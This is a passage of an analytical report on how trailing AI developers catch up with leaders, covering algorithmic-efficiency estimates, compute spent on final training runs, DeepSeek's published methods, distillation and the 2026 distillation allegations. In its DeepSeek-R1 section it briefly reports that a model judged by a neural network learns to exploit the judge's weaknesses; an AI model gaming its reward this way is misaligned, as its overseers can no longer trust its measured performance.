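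An experiment points to a similar rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a representative public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. On a set of fairly easy tests, the newest data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped somewhat, so upgrading both cut the compute needed 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han say this is lower than threefold partly because their models were too small to benefit from some methods, and partly because they left out text written by other models and everything after pretraining.

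Ho's own guess for all of training, including the later stages, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table converts the main estimates into the months needed to close a tenfold compute deficit.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Months on a flat budget | Months if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
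| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models | 1.57 | 61 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 25 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark results of leading models | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All of training | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 7 | 5 |

The disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress matters most for a follower whose compute budget has stopped growing. Its lag could be anywhere from half a year to five years. If its compute still grows fivefold a year, the same estimates put the lag between 5 and 13 months, because the added compute closes much of the gap however fast algorithms improve.

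### Some methods are worth more to the leader

All of these calculations assume that a better method multiplies the value of a developer's compute by the same amount, however much compute the developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training small models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared the LSTM, a leading type of language model before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind today's models. They also compared an early Transformer with a modern one.

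The modern refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale, but replacing the LSTM with the Transformer saved a larger proportion at larger scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to about 10²² operations, the compute of notable models in 2023, the saving from switching to an early Transformer was 352-fold. The Chinchilla advice on dividing compute between parameters and text, which also matters more at scale, multiplied the saving by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The total saving since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two methods that depend on scale account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be as low as 20-fold.

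The extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, so the exact figures are not very reliable. If the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents is up to a quarter larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. An earlier version of the paper put it above 20,000-fold. The two large changes still account for most of the progress in all of these cases.

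A method of this kind widens the gap even when both developers adopt it on the same day. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the method multiplies effective compute by ten at the leader's scale but by three at the follower's. The leader then has 100 times the follower's original compute and the follower has 3 times, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to about 33. On the slopes that Ho and colleagues measured, the capability gap grows by half, from about ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about fifteen. These multipliers are plausible, since the exponents in the experiments imply that a tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large.

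The change in the lag depends on the follower's budget. If its compute grows fivefold a year, the method's benefit grows too, reaching the full tenfold at the leader's present scale. The follower then needs 12 months instead of 10, assuming other methods still improve threefold a year. If its budget stays flat, the benefit never exceeds threefold, so the follower has to make up the whole factor of 33 in other ways, which takes 38 months instead of 25.

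The historical rates may also be too fast for a follower on a flat compute budget, because they come from years in which compute was growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's earlier figures to compare the two cases. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose along its historical path, but every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. At the slower pace, a tenfold deficit takes 43 months to close instead of 23. Nearly all the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers, which a developer can make only once.

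The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't show how much today's followers will gain from the next method, because they already use Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The twofold figure is an assumption from earlier literature, however, and Forethought cites two studies in which this advantage grows with scale, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

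The other reason is that a tenth of the leader's compute may still be a lot. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) distinguishes methods that help at any scale, which together gave about a 3.5-fold compute saving on a small model, from methods that help only with a lot of compute, where the savings reach 10-fold to 50-fold or more. DeepSeek-V3 relied heavily on the second kind. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B, but it was still large enough for those methods to work.

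Better data may favour the follower instead. Patel and Han suggest that carefully selecting text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can learn from nearly everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. If much of recent progress came from data, as Patel and Han's experiment indicates for small models, some of the follower's yearly gains are of little use to the leader.

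## What does a follower save when others have published the method or shown that it works?

The compute ratio used so far is between two training runs, but a developer's budget also has to cover the work of deciding what to train. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. A follower that already knows what works can skip some of this and put a larger share of its budget into the final run.

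### Most research compute goes into exploration

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on compute for research and development (R&D):

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
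| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their totals come from the documents they had to publish. Denain and Wu estimated how many chip-hours the final run of each released model had taken, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour to get the cost.

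OpenAI's figures are less certain. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. Much of the final-run cost comes from one model, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the same rental prices, that run would have cost $130 million at the low ends of both ranges and $1.2 billion at the high ends, which is still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

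A follower can't avoid all the compute used outside the final run. Some of it generates training data, which the follower needs too, and some goes into research for later models. The shares also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Suppose that a leader has 100 units of R&D compute and puts 10 into its final run. A follower has only 10 units, but it can copy so much of what the leader found that it puts 5 into its final run. Its budget is a tenth of the leader's, and its final run is half the size. In general:

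ratio of final runs = ratio of budgets × (leader's share ÷ follower's share)

If both developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a twofold deficit puts the follower 3 months behind instead of 10. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is about three points instead of ten.

The follower in this example spends half of its R&D compute on the final run, more than twice MiniMax's share. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be around 12% or somewhat higher, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to establish whether followers explore less.

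### What a technical report gives away

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described its methods in more detail than most of its rivals have. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the model's design, training settings and training software. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

One method in the report spreads work more evenly among the experts, which are small networks inside such models. A component called the router scores the experts and sends each token to those with the highest scores. If it keeps choosing the same few, the others learn little and the chips that hold the popular ones become a bottleneck. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses.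 After every training step, the software lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. A follower can copy this in a few lines of code and skip testing whether it helps, because DeepSeek published its own comparisons.

Reports like this are especially useful for methods that help only in large models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were hard to see. A small developer that ran its own tests might well have rejected it. Learning that a large developer relies on such a method replaces an experiment that the follower lacked the compute to run.

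DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this design, so the figure is credible. But DeepSeek states that it covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. If final runs used between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as they did at the three companies above, the whole effort would have used $25 million to $58 million of compute. A follower with DeepSeek's report would pay somewhere between the cost of the final run and that of the whole effort.

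The report helps much less with data. It has about ten pages on the training system and about one on how DeepSeek assembled its 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A follower has to collect and clean its own text, and in Patel and Han's experiment with small models, newer data saved more compute than newer recipes did. Much of the engineering is also specific to DeepSeek's hardware. The company's programmers wrote communication software to get the most out of the network links between 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A follower with Huawei chips would have to redo much of that work.

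In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how the company made it from V3 by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward, r. In mathematics the program compares the final result with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. The strength with which training then encourages or discourages an answer is:

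A = (r − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the rewards are 1 and 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. PPO, the older standard method, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

With these rules alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of a difficult American mathematics competition. Guo and colleagues give the learning rate, the number of questions per step, the maximum length of an answer and the number of steps (10,400). They also describe things that work badly, which a company would otherwise have to discover for itself:

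- PPO does much worse than DeepSeek's method at the usual value of one setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.
- When a neural network judges the answers instead of fixed rules, the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore avoided such judges for reasoning problems and used them for general questions only in the last 400 steps.
- Rewarding the model for reasoning in a single language makes the text easier to read but slightly lowers performance.

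The training questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming and 22,000 in science. A follower can learn from the report what kinds of questions to collect and roughly how many, but it has to find questions with reliable answers itself. It also needs a strong model to start from. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took little compute compared with V3's pretraining, so most of the compute goes into a step that a follower still needs after learning the method.

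### Copying GPT-3 took almost two years

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its parameters. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how other developers caught up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months. The first successful reproduction of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. To count as a reproduction, a model had to have the same architecture, be trained from scratch, and achieve results within 2% of the original's. The research collective EleutherAI also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but failed.

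Cottier's central estimates allow a rough comparison of what the original and the copy cost:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Final run as a share of the total | 24% | 28% |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent about an eighth as much as OpenAI, but it had newer chips that may have been up to six times as efficient. Without them, its $6 million cost might have been as much as $36 million, or 73% of OpenAI's. Although Meta was copying a design that OpenAI had published, it still used more than two-thirds of its compute on preliminary experiments and trial and error, and the share that went into the final run was hardly higher than OpenAI's. These figures are rough, since the 90% interval for GPT-3's total cost runs from $15 million to $130 million,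 but they give little reason to expect that a follower can put half of its budget into the final run.

Compute was the main obstacle in Cottier's case studies, followed by expertise. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most ideas were public. Cottier estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters, including finding faults at that scale.

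A follower with a larger compute budget needs less skill to reproduce a published result. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have reproduced GPT-3, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, a team could have afforded failed attempts and less efficient training, and about four people with two years' combined experience would have been enough.

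### Knowing that a result is possible

A leader can also announce a result without publishing the method, and the announcement can still save a follower some tries. Suppose there are eight equally likely research directions and only one works. A developer that tries them one at a time needs 4.5 tries on average. If the leader's announcement contains a hint that rules out four of the directions, a follower needs 2.5 on average. With the full method, it would need only one.

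An announcement that gives no hint about which direction worked also helps if the leader did not know in advance that any of them would. Suppose the leader gave even odds that all eight would fail. Half of such searches succeed, after 4.5 tries on average, and the other half fail after all eight. The average is 6.25 tries per search, or 12.5 per success. A follower that knows one of the eight works needs only 4.5 on average.

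Both savings are smaller if researchers can already tell which directions are promising. The example also assumes that a follower has enough compute for each try. If a method's benefit appears only in a large model, even the reduced number of tries may require more compute than the follower has.

GPT-3 illustrates how followers benefit from proof that a method works. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but according to Cottier at Rethink Priorities, they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up similar projects more than anything else, including sponsored compute and free software. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries after about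 six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months.

OpenAI's o1 is closer to a case where the developer shows only that a method works. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that scores rose with more training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training questions, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

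After that, a rival no longer had to find out whether reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning, or whether the gains would continue with more compute. It still had to find out whether the model first needed human-written examples of reasoning, and whether to reward each step or only the final answer. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero could learn without such examples and from rewards based almost entirely on final answers.

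R1 came out four months after the September 2024 preview of o1, but DeepSeek had already done part of the work. Its researchers had published their reinforcement learning method earlier that year, and V3, released in December, gave them a strong model to train. They have also acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A follower that has most of what it needs and learns which direction to take can therefore lag by as little as four months. How much time o1 saved DeepSeek is unknown, because no public record shows how long OpenAI worked on o1 or how long DeepSeek would have taken without it.

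### Imitation in other industries

Economists have measured the cost of copying in older industries. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) covered 48 new products from American companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as creating it and took 70% as long. The innovating companies estimated the figures for the 14 products that had no imitator yet.

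Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper, usually because the innovator had know-how that patents don't reveal and rivals can't easily get, gained from long experience with similar products.

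If training a model were like the average product in the study, a follower would need 65 units of compute to develop a model that took the leader 100. The final run would use 10 units for either developer, so it would take up about 15% of the follower's compute. The table applies this share and others to a follower with a tenth of the leader's R&D compute. It assumes that the leader puts 10% of its R&D compute into its final run and that both developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

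| Follower's share for the final run | Leader's final run as a multiple of the follower's | Time lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as the leader | 10 | 10 |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 8.1 | 9 |
| 15.4%, from the average imitation cost | 6.5 | 8 |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 4.4 | 7 |
| 50%, as in the first example | 2 | 3 |

The measured shares and the average imitation cost all give a modest saving of one to three months. To get down to three months, a follower has to copy far more cheaply than the average imitator. This is possible in software, because Mansfield and his colleagues included the cost of building factories and starting production, which an imitator of a manufactured product can't skip. But a follower can't skip the final training run either, and a developer has to pay for it again with every new model.

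The 70% figure for time is measured from the start of the imitator's own research to the sale of its product, so it is not a time lag in the sense used here. If a leader worked on a method for two years and a follower began on the day of release, the follower would need about 17 months. A follower that began before the release, as DeepSeek probably did, could finish much sooner after it.

Companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11% in the median case, although by about 30% for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the company would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. AI developers face the same choice between disclosure and secrecy when they decide whether to publish.

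### How much do private methods matter?

A follower saves nothing on a method it never hears about. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ widely in how much they get out of their compute, but also that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models. Their comparison of the top model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model at the end, GPT-4.5, shows how the two findings fit together. They measured scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and divided the improvement of 2.5 as follows:

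| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI's and Meta's own methods | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the two models | −1.3 |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) In their regression, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the advantage of OpenAI's methods over Meta's was equivalent to a little over twice the compute. If a follower's final run is half the size of the leader's, and the leader's unpublished methods give it an advantage of that size, the leader's effective compute rises from 2 times the follower's to more than 4 times. That cancels much of what the follower saved on exploration, but the gap is still smaller than the original tenfold one.

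The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The largest cluster and longest training period that Epoch AI considers likely would give only 1.4 × 10²⁷, even if every chip had run at full 16-bit speed throughout. A tenfold lower figure would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to about 2.1 and shrink the unexplained remainder from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest contribution by far. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without any models from the source of the GPT-4.5 estimate, and compute remained the main reason for progress at the frontier.

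The leading companies' private advantage is harder to estimate. The regression implies that OpenAI gets about ten times as much out of its compute as small developers do, but the margin of error is so wide that the data are also compatible with no advantage. The analysis also excludes reasoning models such as o1, an area where OpenAI had a method that nobody else had published.

Private methods matter more to a follower that wants to reach an older level of performance with less compute. Among the large developers, the compute needed to score about 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. Shared progress and companies' own methods contributed about equally, each reducing the compute about 7-fold. A follower with access only to the shared progress would therefore have achieved about a 7-fold reduction instead of the full 50-fold.

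Even the company that owns a method can't always repeat its best result. After Mertens and colleagues controlled for compute, developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from models that specialise in other tasks and do poorly on a general test, but some probably comes from choices and accidents in training that no report would fully describe.

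### What leading developers still published in 2026

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years. The forecast has held up. OpenAI gave GPT-3's parameter count in its 2020 paper. But Mertens and colleagues had to use outsiders' guesses for the size and training data of the large proprietary models, and Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-4.5's training run partly from satellite images of the site.

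Outsiders know little about how the leaders now divide their compute between experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 but has no breakdown of that total. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI still refers to its estimate for 2024 for how OpenAI divides its R&D compute.

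Leading developers still announce what their models can do, which shows followers what is feasible. Some reveal a little more, as Meta did when it announced how much compute its new pretraining recipe saves. A rival can use that figure to judge how much there is to gain and decide where to look, but can't train a model from it.

Detailed recipes for large models now come mostly from developers behind the leader, such as DeepSeek. If a recipe contains something new to the leader, the leader can use it too, and the ratio of effective compute stays the same. A recipe helps followers catch up when the leader has already found an equally good method in private, since only the other developers then gain. This was probably true of R1, because OpenAI already had a working method for training reasoning models when DeepSeek published its own.

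## What does distillation give a follower, and where does it stop?

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models, to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. A follower can also distill the leader's model without knowing how the leader trained it, but how much it gains depends on how much of the teacher it can see.

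### How a student learns from a teacher

The original form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary training, a text contains one correct next token, and the loss depends only on the probability that the student gave it. If the text reads "She poured the tea into the cup", the student gets no credit for having considered "mug". A teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and "banana" almost nothing, and the student can learn from the whole list. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for each token as:

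loss = −τ² × Σ softmax(z_T/τ) × log softmax(z_S/τ)

z_T and z_S are the raw scores that the teacher and the student give each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature, τ, above one gives unlikely tokens more weight. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with τ = 1. At that temperature, the loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for each token, averaged using the teacher's probabilities as weights. It is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

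A follower can also train the student on the teacher's written answers. It collects questions, sends them to the teacher, throws out poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, like any other text. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to reason in a similar way. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

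The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the grade serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. This helps with tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. In a version called on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies its probabilities at every point in the student's attempt, so the training signal shows where the attempt went wrong as well as how good it was overall.

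Someone who pays to use a model over the internet normally sends text and gets text back. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that these services don't reveal the information needed for the original method. That leaves a follower with these options:

| What the student learns from | What the follower needs | Available through a paid interface? |
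|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | No |
| Written answers | Text | Yes |
| Written reasoning | The text of the reasoning | Only if the provider shows it |
| Marks for the student's attempts | One mark per attempt | Yes, but costly on a large scale |
| Token-by-token feedback on those attempts | The teacher's probabilities | No |

All five are possible with an open-weight teacher, because the follower can run the model on its own chips. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as distilled in large part from Chinese open-weight models.

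### Why a worked solution teaches more than a reward

Suppose a student model with N parameters must learn to solve problems that take 5,000 tokens of reasoning. By the usual approximations, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on one takes 6N, so training on one worked solution from the teacher takes 30,000N operations.

With reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts. If it makes 16 per problem, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, writing them and training on them takes 640,000N operations, 21 times as many as distillation. Many of those attempts also teach the student nothing, because DeepSeek's formula compares each reward with the group's average and gives no signal when all the rewards are the same. If the student solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts fail and get the same reward. At that rate, counting only the problems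 that produce a signal, reinforcement learning takes about 140 times as much compute per problem as distillation.

Even a successful attempt of 5,000 tokens earns only a single mark, which doesn't show which steps mattered, whereas a worked solution provides a target for every token. This comparison leaves out the cost of running the teacher, which a follower pays as a fee. But it has to pay only once, because it can keep good answers and reuse them for later models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for developers short of computing power.

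The advantage shrinks as the student improves. A student that solves half of the problems gets a signal from nearly every group of 16. It also learns from its own mistakes, which a teacher's polished solutions may never include.

DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. It trained another by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

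| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On competition mathematics, distillation closed 78% of the gap between R1 and the model trained by reinforcement learning. On graduate-level science, it closed 43%. If the reinforcement learning run used as many attempts per step as R1-Zero's, it generated more than five million attempts, over six times the number of examples the distilled model was trained on.

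The experiment doesn't test a follower with a tenth of the compute, though. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, hardly more than the student's 32 billion, and Alibaba had already pretrained the student. Smaller students scored lower on AIME, with 69.7% at 14 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 28.9% at 1.5 billion.

### Copying style and copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT looked much better than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's in a blind test and judged around 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

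On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. Training on more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers about subjects covered in Wikipedia. A model trained on these improved quickly at answering such questions and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. The researchers concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take an enormous and far more varied set of examples, perhaps close to the scale of pretraining.

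Reasoning models gave imitators more to copy. A typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 showed little of the work behind it, so a model trained on such answers learned mainly their style. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and checks its results. A student model trained on this output learns to do the same, so it gets more answers right. The training examples also became much longer. Figures in the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* imply an average of about 200 tokens per question in Alpaca, a well-known imitation dataset from 2023, and about 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025. Base models also improved over the same period.

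Distillation still transfers knowledge less well than method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 28.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On graduate-level science, which also requires knowing many facts, it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%.

### How much compute does distillation save?

To find out when distillation beats ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size of the student, the size of the teacher, and the amount of text each one got. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities. A single formula predicted the students' loss to within about 1%:

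L_S = L_T + K × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N the student's parameter count and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. As the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, the bracket shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through L_T.

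K reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

K = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_alone is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are again fitted constants. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises K. Beyond some point the rise in K outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A follower with a small model therefore can't always gain by switching to the best available teacher.

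Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. By the usual approximations, the full bill is:

compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. A teacher with three times the student's parameters takes as much compute to run as the student takes to train. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer that has to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to use all its compute for ordinary training.

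A follower is in a better position because the leader has already trained the teacher. In that case, distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute until the student's training compute reaches a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up and eventually does better. The experiments don't show how large distillation's advantage is for a follower today, because they used far smaller models and the teacher's full output probabilities, which rivals can't buy.

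Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the size of that head start from indirect evidence. Judging by models distilled from R1, distillation can match the effect of several times as much pretraining compute on graduate-level science and orders of magnitude more on mathematics. The effect looks smaller across broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

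If distillation saves a follower a factor of four in training compute, a tenfold deficit has the same effect as a 2.5-fold one. With both developers' effective compute growing 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, the time lag would fall from 10 months to 4. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall from about ten points to about four. The leader can't cancel this advantage by distilling too, because it has no stronger model to learn from when it trains its best one.

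### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Most of the traffic concerned programming, the use of software tools and other work by AI agents. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

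Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check the account records behind its claims. The US government made similar accusations in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the three that Anthropic had named. According to *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026), the agencies call distillation legitimate and useful but accuse the companies of using it maliciously to extract restricted capabilities.

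China's foreign ministry called the claims baseless (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had been milder at talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. Reuters reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. V3's web data did contain answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek had already denied in its R1 paper that it intentionally added any in the final phase of pretraining.

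American companies distil their rivals' models too. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Lambert, who recounts this in *The distillation panic*, objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He thinks the wrongdoing is evading access rules and extracting hidden information, and that hasty laws against distillation would hurt American academics and small companies most.

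Sources also disagree about how much the harvested material helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

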